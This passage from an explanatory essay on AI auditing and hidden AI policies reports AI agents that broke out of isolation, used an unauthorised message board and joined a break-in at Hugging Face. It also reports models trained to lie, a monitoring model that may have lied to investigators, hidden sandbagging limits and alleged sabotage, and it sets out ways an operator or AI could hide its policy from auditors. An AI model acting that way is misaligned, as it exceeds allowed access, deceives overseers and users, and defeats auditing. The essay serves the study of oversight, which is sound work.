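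The researchers measured success by the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. When the probe saw only the yes-or-no answers, that chance stayed at about 0.50, the same as guessing, however many queries or weights it had. Adding access to the raw score raised the chance by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the answer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

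The probe was applied to each answer separately, for a classifier it hadn't been trained on. An auditor who can also query the lender through an ordinary account can catch the false answer without internal access. Internal access therefore seems decisive only when the auditor can't check an answer independently.

#### Lies

In the third task, the language models judged whether statements were true, and some had instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had these instructions and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The table shows how well the probes separated lies from honest replies, on the same scale as before.

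| Access | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing one hidden layer helped a lot, but each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access also varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so full access could raise the score much more for Mistral's model.

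These high scores apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew an answer when the person asking had harmful intentions. On one kind, two models' probes did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes became too specialised. A real auditor can't be sure of having examples of the lies that matter, so 0.67 is probably the better guide.

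#### When one resource can replace another

The researchers' best score depended on their access, the number of queries and the computing power they used. Two of these resources can substitute for each other if different combinations of them give the same best score. In the lie test, 3,000 replies without hidden layers scored 0.90, nearly as good as the 0.92 from 100 replies with one hidden layer. A company that won't reveal any hidden layers could therefore partly compensate by allowing 30 times as many queries. This would not work for manipulated answers, because extra queries did not improve the score when the researchers saw only yes-or-no answers.

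The researchers describe P as a lower bound because they tried only certain probes. Another method might do better with the same resources, so a low score does not prove that an auditor must fail. A better black-box method could also change how many queries it takes to replace a hidden layer. However, the charts report the best of 64 runs as measured on the test data, so individual scores look somewhat better than an auditor with one attempt should expect.

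The study did not test access to training data or to records of what a system has done. Training data was important in Anthropic's auditing game, and records were central to the most serious recent investigation.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and it investigated on the following terms:

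| Condition | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Staff | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, after an initial plan for two days |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events from 26 June to 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
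| Queries | The public model GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, apart from the general scope and terms |

The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and whether the hacking test contributed. METR could not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern or what the agents might have done in other circumstances.

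This was almost the reverse of black-box access. The investigators could read reasoning that users never see, but they couldn't test how the main model behaved in slightly different situations. OpenAI said that it had restricted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The records could show what the agents did, but it would take an experiment to find out, for example, whether they would have attacked if their tasks had been solvable.

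More records helped METR's investigation. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample tends to omit agents that found the message board but stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the board. To check for gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked in its data for the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

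Computing power was also a constraint. METR used roughly $400,000 in free credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, an AI system could read all of them once in about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

People could not have read that much in six days, so even with complete records METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself needed auditing because it made up the other 5% or so of the agents. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

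OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from omissions noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

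### Why companies limit access

Companies give three main reasons for limiting access, the first of which is protecting trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take confidential information to rivals. Proposed safeguards include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

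The other reasons to refuse internal access are privacy and security. A model's training data may contain personal information, and someone with access to the model may be able to extract that data, copy the model's abilities or get round its safeguards. But as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* points out, people can do all of this through ordinary queries, so refusing internal access reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

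The dispute over secrets is harder to settle because the same information can help both a rival and an auditor. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI removed details in METR's report about how the company had trained and used the main model. Those details could help a competitor, but they might also help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But two people told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that this lasted until at least 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports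 by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes secrets but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

Letting evaluators disclose cuts is useful because readers then at least know that something is missing. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If so, an auditor's verdict is worth little unless other experts can examine the evidence behind it. Such scrutiny seems right for a new kind of risk, but less necessary for an approval rate, which any competent auditor would measure in much the same way.

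### Commitments to hire auditors

In the United States, access still depends mostly on the company's consent. California's AI safety law defines reportable incidents narrowly, and it did not require the break-in at Hugging Face to be reported. Companies can also choose their evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as the first evaluator to work inside the company.

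The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

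These dates implement an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The announced commitment sets a date for hiring an auditor but doesn't specify a minimum number of queries, a level of internal access or a right to publish. A company could meet it by giving an auditor full access to its models and records, or by paying one to send a few thousand questions to its public chatbot.

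## Whether a capable AI's policy could stay hidden

A company can restrict what an official auditor sees, but it can't keep a popular AI's answers from the people who use it. How long the AI's policy stays secret depends mainly on which part of it the company wants to hide:

| What the operator hides | How long it could stay secret | What usually ends the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual conduct, such as what the AI refuses to do | hours to weeks | ordinary use |
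| A rare exception | months to decades | an alert user or pooled records |
| The reasons behind its conduct | indefinitely, if outsiders see only outputs | an admission, a leak or access to internal records |
| Its next particular action | until it acts, if the choice is random | the action itself |

This is a rough estimate for an AI with hundreds of millions of users, assuming it has a billion conversations a day, or about 11,600 a second. Measuring how often it does something to within 1 percentage point takes about 9,600 random conversations, and the AI has that many in under a second.

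More complicated habits take longer to learn, but not much longer. Suppose the AI's rule for one topic is 600 characters long, or 4,800 bits. The relative-entropy bound implies that an observer who starts by treating all rules of that length as equally likely will make, on average, at most about 166,000 predictions that are off by 10 percentage points or more. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns the topic, the AI has 166,000 conversations about it in about four hours.

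No outsider sees all those conversations, and no computer could compare 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible rules. The bound limits the evidence an observer needs, but not the work of collecting and interpreting it. In practice, someone has to suspect the right rule, and Grok 4's users took about two days to do so.

The reasons for a policy can stay hidden much longer than the policy itself. An AI that often recommends its maker's products may have learned to do so from deliberate training or from flattering reviews in its data, and outsiders who see only its answers may never be able to tell which.

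Knowing an AI's policy is enough to predict its next action only if the AI always does the same thing in the same situation. If it chooses at random and picks one option 70% of the time, even someone with a complete copy of the policy will guess wrong at least 30% of the time.

### How long a rare exception could last

Suppose the AI shows some behaviour once in 10 million conversations, and users recognise and report one occurrence in 10,000. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. If N is the number of conversations a day, f the frequency of the behaviour and r the share of occurrences that someone reports, the average wait for the first report is

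1 / (N × f × r) = 1 / (1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10,000) = 100 days.

The behaviour occurs about 100 times a day, but a report arrives only once every 100 days on average. If occurrences are independent, there is a 50% chance of a report within 69 days and a 10% chance of none within 230.

A single report may not convince anyone, because language models make many odd mistakes. If nobody investigates until five people have complained, the average wait is 500 days, and someone still has to notice that the five complaints are about the same thing.

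Private, personalised answers make a hidden policy harder to detect. Someone who gets slightly biased advice about a pension has no standard answer to compare it with, and may never mention it to anyone. If there are 100 such cases a day and only one in a million is reported, the first report will take an average of 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

Pooled records can shorten the wait. If 1% of users shared their conversations with researchers, the researchers would receive 10 million conversations a day, of which about one would contain the behaviour. An AI auditor that read them all and recognised one example in ten would find its first in about 10 days. At 2,000 tokens per conversation and the rate limit OpenAI gave METR, the auditor would need about 50 minutes to read a day's records.

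False alarms would be the larger problem. If the auditor wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 100,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, or about 1,000 for every real example. Researchers could pick out the real examples only if those examples shared something that the false alarms lacked.

An auditor without such records would need about 30 million random queries for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The hidden-branch theorem implies that choosing queries cleverly helps little if each one can test only one possible trigger.

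Forecasting may reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a given harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries. At that ratio, 30,000 tests might give some warning of what 30 million would reveal. But the tester has to know which behaviour to look for, and the tests might give no warning of an exception that depends on a secret phrase.

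### What it costs to slow discovery

An operator can delay discovery by making the AI act on its secret less often, but the average number of times it does so before the first report stays the same. In the example, that number is 10,000, whether it takes 100 days or ten years to reach. An operator who benefits each time therefore gets the same total benefit on average, but more slowly. However, if the AI needs to act on the secret only once, there is a 99.99% chance that nobody will report it.

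Randomising makes each answer less informative. Suppose a neutral AI would recommend its maker's product in 10% of relevant answers. If the operator raises this to 12%, an auditor who knows the neutral rate needs about 1,500 answers to detect the bias, by the same calculation as for substituted models. Those answers contain about 30 extra recommendations. If the operator raises the rate to only 11%, the auditor needs about 5,700 answers, which contain about 57 extra recommendations.

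A smaller bias can therefore gain the operator more in total before anyone detects it. But 5,700 answers are few for a popular AI, so this works only until someone thinks to check. Users also get inconsistent answers, with a recommendation one day and none the next for the same question.

An AI can also complete a task in the way that reveals least about its policy. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) presents a method for doing this by minimising the Fisher information, which measures how much the observed actions narrow down an estimate of the agent's probabilities. For one class of problems, halving that information doubles the observer's error. The AI would probably be less efficient, since the least revealing route to a goal may not be the fastest.

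Treating users differently could also help hide a policy. If the AI had a separate policy for each of 1,000 groups, measuring one habit to within 1 percentage point in every group would take 9.6 million conversations, compared with 9,600 for a single policy. But the operator would have to test and maintain all 1,000 policies, and two friends who compared answers might notice the difference in minutes, as Instacart's shoppers did with prices.

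Frequent policy changes make old observations less useful for predicting what the AI will do next. If the operator in the 100-day example replaced the behaviour every 30 days, each version would have a 26% chance of being reported while in use. But users keep old conversations, so a change doesn't destroy the evidence. Businesses that build on the AI also have to check that their products still work after each change.

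Frequent changes can harm the operator more directly when people adapt to what they think the policy is. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of earlier ones. It proves that hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes. If each rule counts 90% as much in that average as the one after it, the decision-maker can make 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as many mistakes. This is a worst-case result, so the usual increase may be much smaller.

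### Does secrecy stop people from gaming the rules?

Operators often defend secrecy by arguing that people game rules they know. A borrower who knows a lender's formula might open extra credit cards to raise their score without becoming more likely to repay. Someone who knows which words an AI's safety filter blocks can avoid them.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, tested this argument for cases where people learn a hidden rule from other people's results. They define the price of opacity as

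error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when people know the rule.

A simple lending example shows how this price can arise. Suppose everyone with an honest score of at least 600 would repay, nobody else would, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 20 points. A lender that expects this sets its cut-off at 620. If it publishes the cut-off, people with honest scores from 600 to 619 raise them to 620, while people below 600 can't reach it, so the lender approves everyone who would repay and nobody else.

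Now suppose the lender hides the cut-off and people think it is 610. People with scores from 600 to 609 raise them to 610, and those with scores from 610 to 619 do nothing. The lender refuses both groups, although all of them would have repaid. If people think the cut-off is 630, those with scores from 600 to 609 wrongly conclude they have no chance, and many others inflate their scores more than they need to.

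Ghalme and colleagues ran simulations with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. When each borrower had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen 4,096, it still added about 4 points. When borrowers had little information, the lender refused about half of the qualified borrowers who would have got loans under a published rule.

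The researchers simulated borrowers' responses and used Prosper's own risk ratings to decide who was qualified. They also assumed that the lender chose its rule as if everyone would know it. A lender that could predict what people would believe might do better.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) examined a lender that takes people's initial beliefs into account. While people had little information, hiding a fixed rule worked as well as the paper's alternative or better. But on credit card fraud data, this advantage disappeared within 100 shared results, even though 5% of them were false.

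Their alternative is to publish two rules and toss a coin to decide which one applies to each applicant. Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and faking the evidence for either rule costs $600. With one known rule, faking is worthwhile. With the coin toss, faking the evidence for one rule gives only a 50% chance of a loan, worth $500 on average, and faking both costs $1,200. Neither is worthwhile, even though everyone knows both rules.

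In the experiments, such mixtures improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on the fraud data, 8 on consumer credit data and 15 on housing data. They helped only when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. The method treats identical applicants differently, and an honest applicant who satisfies only one rule is rejected half the time. People must also be able to check that the operator really tosses the coin.

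Partial disclosure can work better than either secrecy or full openness. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of an employer that announces two possible interview topics but not which one it will use. On artificial data, a classifier was 88.4% accurate when people knew its rule, 94.5% when they knew only that it was one of two, and 99.2% when they knew only that it was one of three. These figures assume that people make an effort only if it will satisfy every possible rule. Geary and Gouk found that this advantage, too, fades once people can work out the real rule.

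There is therefore a good case that a capable AI's policy could stay hidden in the short term, especially when few people compare notes. The case is weaker for an AI that millions of people use and discuss every day.

### A policy that works even when everyone knows it

Cryptographers faced a similar problem in the 19th century. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is short and easy to replace if someone steals it, whereas replacing a whole system is slow and expensive.

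Security patrols can apply the same idea by publishing the probabilities and hiding each day's choice. Suppose one patrol protects two airport terminals. An attacker gains 3 from hitting terminal A when it is unprotected, 1 from hitting terminal B when it is unprotected, and nothing from hitting a terminal with a patrol. If the patrol goes to A with probability c, and otherwise to B, the attacker's expected gain is 3(1 − c) at A and c at B. The patrol does best by making these equal, which gives c = ¾.

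| Patrol plan | Attacker's expected gain at A | Attacker's expected gain at B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 0 | 1 |
| At each terminal half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| At A 75% of the time, at B 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the last plan, an attacker who knows the probabilities can expect to gain only 0.75. But the patrol has to choose at random. If it spent three days at A and every fourth day at B, an attacker who noticed the pattern could wait for the fourth day and gain 3 at A.

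*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes real systems based on this approach. Los Angeles International Airport used one to place road checkpoints and assign bomb-detection dogs, and the US Federal Air Marshals used another to assign armed guards to flights. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the usual justification is that attackers can watch the defender over time, so the defender gains a reputation for choosing actions with particular probabilities.

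Hiding the probabilities often wouldn't help. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, in many security games, the defender's best plan to announce is also a best response when the attacker can't observe it, so the defender doesn't have to guess whether anyone is watching. The result requires that any guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of them, and it can fail if an attacker can hit several targets at once. The defender also needs to know what the attacker wants.

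An AI company could publish its safety rules and the share of suspicious accounts that its staff check, but keep secret which accounts are randomly chosen. An AI that negotiates for its user could follow a published strategy and hide only the highest price the user will pay. Its offers might gradually reveal that price, but the user could have a different limit in the next negotiation.

This approach can't protect a policy that works only because people don't know about it. If users knew that an AI favoured its maker's products, they could discount its recommendations, so the operator is protected only until they find out.

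### Who finds out first

The first people to learn a secret policy are usually those with the most records and the strongest reason to study them. Employees may know it from the start. A rival that has collected millions of an AI's answers may understand how it usually behaves better than any regulator, and a reseller can see how it treats thousands of customers. These groups may profit from staying quiet. The 100 days in the example are the average time to the first report, so someone could have been exploiting the behaviour for months by then.

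Individual users have fewer results to learn from, and Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy disproportionately harmed borrowers with few connections. One simulated borrower would have got a loan without changing the application. But the lender had refused everyone in that borrower's network except one person, so the borrower drew the wrong conclusion, changed the application and was refused.

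A company can also reveal a secret itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card, a document about the model's abilities and safeguards, described limits on help with developing advanced language models. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the card's statement that these limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 300,000 of the billion daily conversations in the example.

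That is 3,000 times as common as the example's rare behaviour, but it might have been harder to recognise, because a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary mistake. Nobody knows how long users would have taken to find it without the system card. Researchers objected as soon as they read about it, and Anthropic reversed the policy within days. It kept the restrictions but agreed to tell users when they applied, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

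### The harm from half-correct inferences

People can notice a real pattern and still get its cause wrong. ProPublica may have done this with COMPAS, when the way it treated age made race look more important. In November 2026, some users accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning projects. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes a developer who compared a model that Claude had managed for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini had trained for 4,000. The developer then asked Gemini to review other projects, and Gemini reported "active decisions" to slow down the tools.

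An Anthropic employee, Edwin Arbus, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work and that Claude sometimes made mistakes or was too cautious. Arbus also acknowledged the hidden limits in Fable 5's first two days.

The users may have been partly right about Claude's performance. Breunig (2026) points out in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that Anthropic had openly limited the newer Fable 5.2's progress in some areas of AI research during training, and had said the model was only about as good in those areas as its cheaper Opus 5.5. A user who expected Fable 5.2 to be better at everything could have seen a real weakness and mistaken it for sabotage. Breunig also warns that a model's apology is not evidence of what it did or why.

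The earlier secrecy made the accusation more believable and Anthropic's denial less convincing. If the accusation is wrong, developers may abandon sound work or pay to redo it. If it is right, a reputation for false alarms could delay the discovery.

A better test would give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same research tasks many times, along with ordinary programming tasks for comparison. If Fable 5.2 matched Opus 5.5 on the research tasks and beat it on the programming tasks, the results would fit the limits Anthropic announced. If it did clearly worse than Opus 5.5 on research, those limits would not fully explain the results, but sabotage would be only one possible cause.
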